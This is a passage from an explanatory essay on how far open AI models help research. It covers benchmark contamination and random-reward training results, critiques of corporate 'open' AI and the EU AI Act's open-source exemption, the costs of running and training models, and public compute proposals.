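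Finding the problems in the training data would not have proved that they caused the gains. To test that, researchers could have compared the gains on problems that were in the data with the gains on problems that were not. With weights alone, they can make a rough version of this comparison by separating the problems whose text the model can complete from the rest, but a model may have seen a problem that it can't recite. The most direct test would be to remove the problems from the data and train the model again.

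The Open Source AI Definition accepts a detailed description of the training data, called data information, in place of the data itself. That description would have answered part of the question. A list of sources might have included a public repository of the test, and the processing code would have shown whether and how Alibaba tried to filter out test problems. Researchers could then have searched any public sources that were still unchanged, but not private data.

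### Studies that used checkpoints and open data

The final weights also don't show when a model acquired an ability. To study this, Mao and colleagues took checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B from pre-training, which uses mostly web text, and from mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen data. They trained each checkpoint on synthetic school-level arithmetic, with either correct or random rewards.

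After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards improved the average score by more than 0.5 points. After 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points from 2.5 per cent, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3 points. When that pre-training was followed by 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

The last figure needs some caution. Four of the eight runs accounted for most of the gain, and random rewards produced an average gain of more than 10 points at only three of the twelve mid-training checkpoints. At another, the score fell by 11.8 points. This may be why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit from random rewards when they tested the finished OLMo-2 model.

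Mao and colleagues also trained the last pre-training checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more on average, whichever of the two had written the answers. Chen and colleagues' explanation, that stronger models write fewer wrong answers, cannot account for this difference because the answers were identical, so something in the model itself must have changed.

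Data information would not have been enough for this study, which needed checkpoints. Version 1.0 does not require checkpoints, and a description of the data cannot replace them. The researchers could have learned from a description that the data changed at mid-training, but not which part of the change mattered.

For some purposes, a description of the training data is enough. The chip company AMD built Instella, a fully open model with 3 billion parameters, largely from Ai2's code and open datasets. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Instella* that they also trained it on 28.5 million tokens of synthetic mathematics, which they made by changing the numbers in training questions from GSM8K, a test of school-level problems. This description is enough to tell anyone reading the model's GSM8K score that it was trained on very similar questions, but checking whether any of the variants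 match the test questions would require the data.

The same disclosure shows that AMD used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write the variants, so even a fully open model with public training data can contain traces of another model whose data is secret.

### Whether findings apply to closed models

Closed models may be larger than any fully open one, and their developers may use training methods unknown to outsiders. Researchers cannot learn the effects of those differences by studying a fully open model. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that earlier fully open models of 3 billion parameters scored well below even open-weight models of similar size on difficult tests.

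The Qwen case is a reason to be careful about generalizing, because findings from one open model often failed to hold for another. Shao and colleagues repeated their experiments on eight more models and found that random and incorrect rewards almost never helped outside the Qwen family. Two published training methods that had worked well on Qwen also mostly failed when they tried them on Llama and OLMo. Mao and colleagues found that large gains from random rewards appeared later in OLMo-3 than in OLMo-2, and not at all in the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 checkpoints they tested. None of these experiments included a closed model. If a result does not carry over between two open models of about the same size, there is little reason to assume it holds for a much larger product.

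The finding that a score can rise without any useful feedback applies more widely than the 21.4-point gain, which was measured with one model on one test. It matters to anyone evaluating a training method. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including random rewards as a control. A company could do the same with its own models, whether or not it published the results.

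Researchers can also run some of the tests they use on open models on closed ones. Anyone can type the first part of a test problem into a chatbot and see whether it reproduces the rest. If it does so without searching the web, that shows the model memorised the problem. If it doesn't, a filter or a hidden instruction may have prevented it, so researchers can conclude little about the training data.

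Some questions call for a closed product. Michaelov and colleagues accept that studies of how AI affects people should normally use the systems people actually use, and that a single harmful response can matter even if nobody can reproduce it. For most other work they recommend open weights, and argue that a closed model's reported performance is generally not a good enough reason to choose it. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models so that others can repeat the work. Their advice is sound when the model is a tool for studying something else, such as a collection of texts, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the most capable systems can do.

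Companies could make closed models easier to study without publishing the weights. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that companies let researchers choose an exact version, keep old versions available and offer the model without the product built around it. OpenAI once offered the original GPT-3 in roughly this form, with access to word probabilities. Such access would make evaluation and comparison much more reliable, but researchers would still need the internal states for mechanistic work and the training data to know whether it included the test.

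## Whether open models reduce dependence on large companies for compute and data

A researcher with a fully open model has its weights, code and data, but still needs chips to run it and many more to train another. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that a few large companies control these resources, and that releasing models therefore does little to reduce the companies' power.

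Widder, Whittaker and West published the argument first in a long preprint, *Open (For Business)* (2023), and then in a shorter version in Nature, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). The Nature version makes the same central claim but cuts or condenses the preprint's history of OpenAI, its account of the leak of Meta's first Llama model and its section on lobbying over the European Union's AI Act.

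### What openness provides and what stays concentrated

Widder and colleagues grant that outsiders can inspect, reuse and build on open models, and that the most open releases allow audits that would otherwise be impossible. They consider openness necessary but not sufficient for a fairer AI market, because it does not change who controls four resources.

Compute is the most important of these dependencies. Running a popular model for the public can cost more than training it, so a company that rents out servers gains customers when a free model becomes popular. The 2023 preprint cited an analyst's estimate that Microsoft would need $4 billion of infrastructure to put ChatGPT into Bing. Demand for servers explains Amazon, Google and Microsoft's interest in open models better than it explains Meta's, because Meta had no cloud business when it released Llama.

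A company gains by releasing a model's weights and keeping its training data private. It earns a reputation for openness, while competitors cannot copy the data and copyright holders cannot search it for their work. Public data can only partly replace this private data, because preparing it takes a lot of labour. BLOOM's developers, for example, combined 498 datasets and filtered out spam and other noise. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that whoever runs a service also has the advantage of collecting its users' questions and corrections, and rarely shares them.

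Companies pay workers, often at low wages, to label data and rate a model's answers. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of this work but not the means to repeat it. Companies can also benefit from unpaid work. After Llama leaked in 2023, a Google engineer wrote in a leaked memo that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor". Outside developers were improving a model with Meta's architecture, so Meta could put their improvements straight into its products.

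Researchers also rely on development software from large companies. Most build models with PyTorch, which Meta created, and Google created its main rival, TensorFlow. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that PyTorch's popularity made it easier for Meta to use outside work in its products. Each model that a company releases in its own framework gives developers another reason to learn that framework. Google also designed TensorFlow to run well on its own chips, which it rents out.

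The preprint supports these claims with older examples. Google released its Android phone system as open source. The British competition authority found in 2022 that this had encouraged competition among apps but had not made it easier to build a rival system. IBM invested $1 billion in Linux in 1999, partly to weaken Microsoft. The IBM case also counts against the thesis, because IBM, acting in its own interest, supported an alternative to a dominant rival.

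### The word "open" in the EU AI Act

Widder and colleagues also argue that companies use the word "open" to influence regulation. While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google, the head of Microsoft's GitHub and a software trade group warned that the rules would harm open source development. The preprint describes these warnings as lobbying for exemptions from basic documentation duties, although documentation is much of what openness is supposed to provide.

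The final Act did include an exemption. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. An open source provider is exempt from the first two duties if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if it publishes the weights along with information about the architecture and how to use the model. It does not have to publish training data or training code to qualify. It must still publish the summary, which is much less detailed than the data information required by the Open Source AI Definition.

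The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into that category. The European Commission narrowed the exemption further in its July 2025 guidelines. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research, bans commercial use or sets a threshold on the number of users, so Llama's user limit would disqualify it. The provider also may not charge for access.

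In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse examined the incentive the EU AI Act gives developers to call their models open source. The paper did much to establish the term "open-washing". They compared more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness and found that many were "open weight" at best. They argued that many providers withheld information about training data to avoid scientific and legal scrutiny, and warned against judging openness by a single feature such as the licence. The Act requires more than an open licence, but a developer can still qualify for its open-source exemptions without giving anyone access to the training data.

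The charge of self-interested lobbying is well supported for 2023, but it does not show that the exemption mainly benefits large companies. Their biggest models are likely to exceed the compute threshold, and their custom licences often fail the Commission's test. According to the preprint, OpenAI, which Microsoft backed, asked for strict rules on future, more powerful models while GitHub asked for leniency, and both positions served Microsoft. That may be true, but the explanation is hard to test because it accounts for opposite positions.

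The preprint includes an objection from the computer scientist Zeerak Talat, who feared that an exemption would shift the burden from the original developer to small firms that adapt its model. That objection is now weaker because, under the 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

### The cost of running a leading model

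Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Loading it requires enough chips to hold all of them in memory:

number of chips = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory per chip

According to *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 GB of memory and rented for $4.00 an hour in August 2026. The Moonshot AI model page has an "8-bit" tag, which means one byte per parameter. The other rows show the effect of using more or less memory per parameter.

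| Precision | Bytes per parameter | Size of weights | H200 chips | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 5,600 GB | 40 | $160 |
| 8-bit | 1 | 2,800 GB | 20 | $80 |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 1,400 GB | 10 | $40 |

These are minimums, because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and at 8 bits the 20 chips would have only 20 GB to spare between them. 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Kimi uses only about 104 billion of its parameters at a time. That reduces the calculation required but not the memory needed to hold the whole model. At $80 an hour, a month of continuous use would cost about $57,600.

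Most researchers would pay someone else to run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). A study with 10,000 questions of 500 tokens each and answers of 1,000 tokens would cost $110, less than renting 20 chips for an hour and a half. But the researcher would then be using the open model much like a closed one, without access to its internal states. The one remaining advantage is that another company could host the same weights if Moonshot raised its price or withdrew the service.

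### What a small laboratory can train

Luo and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, trained Puro-2B, a family of two-billion-parameter models, on RTX 5090 chips, which Nvidia sells for gaming. They published the weights, checkpoints, code and data, although some of the datasets have restrictive licences. A version that cost about $4,400 to train had a higher average score on 15 tests than Qwen2-1.5B, a small Alibaba model from 2024. The best version cost about $6,900. By the same accounting, repeating the training of SmolLM3-3B, another small open model, would cost $719,000.

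The low figures cover only the computing time for the final training run, not data preparation, trial experiments, failed runs or salaries. They are based on a price of $0.31 per chip-hour, which the researchers calculated from their own hardware and electricity costs because Nvidia's licence terms discourage companies from renting these chips out. The researchers estimate that an RTX 5090 provides about 2.7 times as much computing per dollar as an H200, so the best run might cost nearly $19,000 on rented H200s.

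At this scale, a researcher can change the training data and see what happens. Luo and colleagues continued training one checkpoint in different ways, including one version with shuffled data and another with the more highly rated examples last. The second version did as well as they would have expected from shuffled data with 1.65 times the budget. When they also changed the learning rate and averaged several checkpoints, this rose to 2.4 times. The full method kept its advantage after they gave both models the same further training in mathematics.

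The same approach makes it affordable to test for contamination or a source of bias by retraining. A laboratory could train two models, one with the suspect text in its data and one without, for $4,400 each in computing time. It could not use these small models to learn whether the effect would be as large in a model with a thousand times as many parameters, or to study abilities they lack.

Even this project depended on companies. An investment firm, Yanfu Investments, donated the computing resources, which grew from 24 chips to 96 in the second stage. Nvidia disables fast communication between its gaming chips. The researchers modified Nvidia's software to restore this feature, but Nvidia's licence terms prevented them from publishing part of the method. They could not get Nvidia's newer data-centre chips because of "policy and cost constraints".

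### How far power has spread since 2024

In 2023, Widder and colleagues wrote that, with few exceptions, only a handful of large technology companies could build and deploy large AI systems from start to finish. They called products based on those companies' models "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". Such products are now often based on models from companies outside that group. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot had overtaken models from two other Chinese companies, Xiaomi and DeepSeek. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

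Other estimates of the gap are larger. The research group Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, compared 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers cannot have trained on their questions. Results also vary with the task. Kimi ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 in Willison's comparison of scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but 问舟 reported that it ranked 13th on Agent Arena, which scores models on real users' tasks.

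A lag of a few months matters little to most researchers, since a study often takes longer than that. The price advantage is smaller than people often assume, since Kimi costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies may widen their lead by training directly on feedback from their users. That would support the argument about data, because releasing a model's weights does not give others access to the company's users.

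The evidence on compute favours Widder and colleagues. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion combined on capital projects that year. Microsoft's share was about $170 billion, though this covers far more than the single product in the 2023 estimate of $4 billion. Chinese laboratories rely on American chips that export rules restrict. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses all access to such chips through overseas data centres.

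These developments fit the view of Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), who describe AI as a stack of components controlled by different parties and reject a simple division into open and closed. More organisations can now produce a strong model, but they still compete for chips from very few suppliers.

Meta's behaviour is harder to reconcile with the preprint's thesis. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Llama 4 would be the last of its family and that Meta was turning towards closed models. If free labour and influence over standards were as valuable as the preprint suggests, Meta would have had good reason to keep releasing weights. The reported shift does support a related concern, that researchers who rely on a company's releases have no say in whether there will be more. They can keep the weights they have, but an old model becomes less useful for studying current ones.

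### Public compute and other remedies

Open Future, which campaigns for digital commons, largely accepted the critique. In *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023), it agreed that openness can strengthen powerful companies as well as challenge them, but insisted that any alternative to their AI "must be, among other things, open". It asked the European Union to fund public computing facilities, treat training data as a commons, and require those who profit from the data to contribute something back. Stasenko, whose company Pleias built an open dataset of two trillion tokens, argues that both public compute and a data commons are necessary, because without public compute, open data simply supplies the companies that already have chips.

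Tan and colleagues want governments to pay for running models as well as training them. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States is an existing example. It hosts open-weight models that researchers can use remotely and, unlike an ordinary paid service, lets them read and alter a model's internal states, so they can do interpretability research without renting a cluster. For a model the size of Kimi, this would be more practical than giving every laboratory 20 chips.

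Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025 with its weights, training code and the means to reconstruct its data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB at 16 bits, so two H200 chips can run it comfortably. The researchers trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer, so they did not need to rent from a cloud company, but they still depended on Nvidia for the chips.

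Public projects have not matched the leading companies. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, has more than 10 million chip-hours, over 400 times as many as the best Puro-2B run used, although the chips differ. Tan and colleagues call the quality of its models so far "unremarkable" compared with Qwen or Kimi. They say that earlier European projects divided public resources so thinly that none had enough compute for a frontier model. They cite GPS and the Hubble telescope, both produced by governments, in response to people who expect public AI to be inefficient. Those examples show that public bodies can do difficult technical work, but not that they can keep pace with companies that release a new model every few months. However, many studies do not need the newest model.

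Widder and colleagues do not think public models would be enough either. In the Nature version, they argue that openness will achieve little unless governments also enforce competition law and protect people's data. Competition authorities could, for instance, stop a cloud company from favouring its own models over its customers', and privacy law could limit how much a company learns from its users' conversations. Privacy law would also sometimes prevent open developers from publishing the training data that researchers want.
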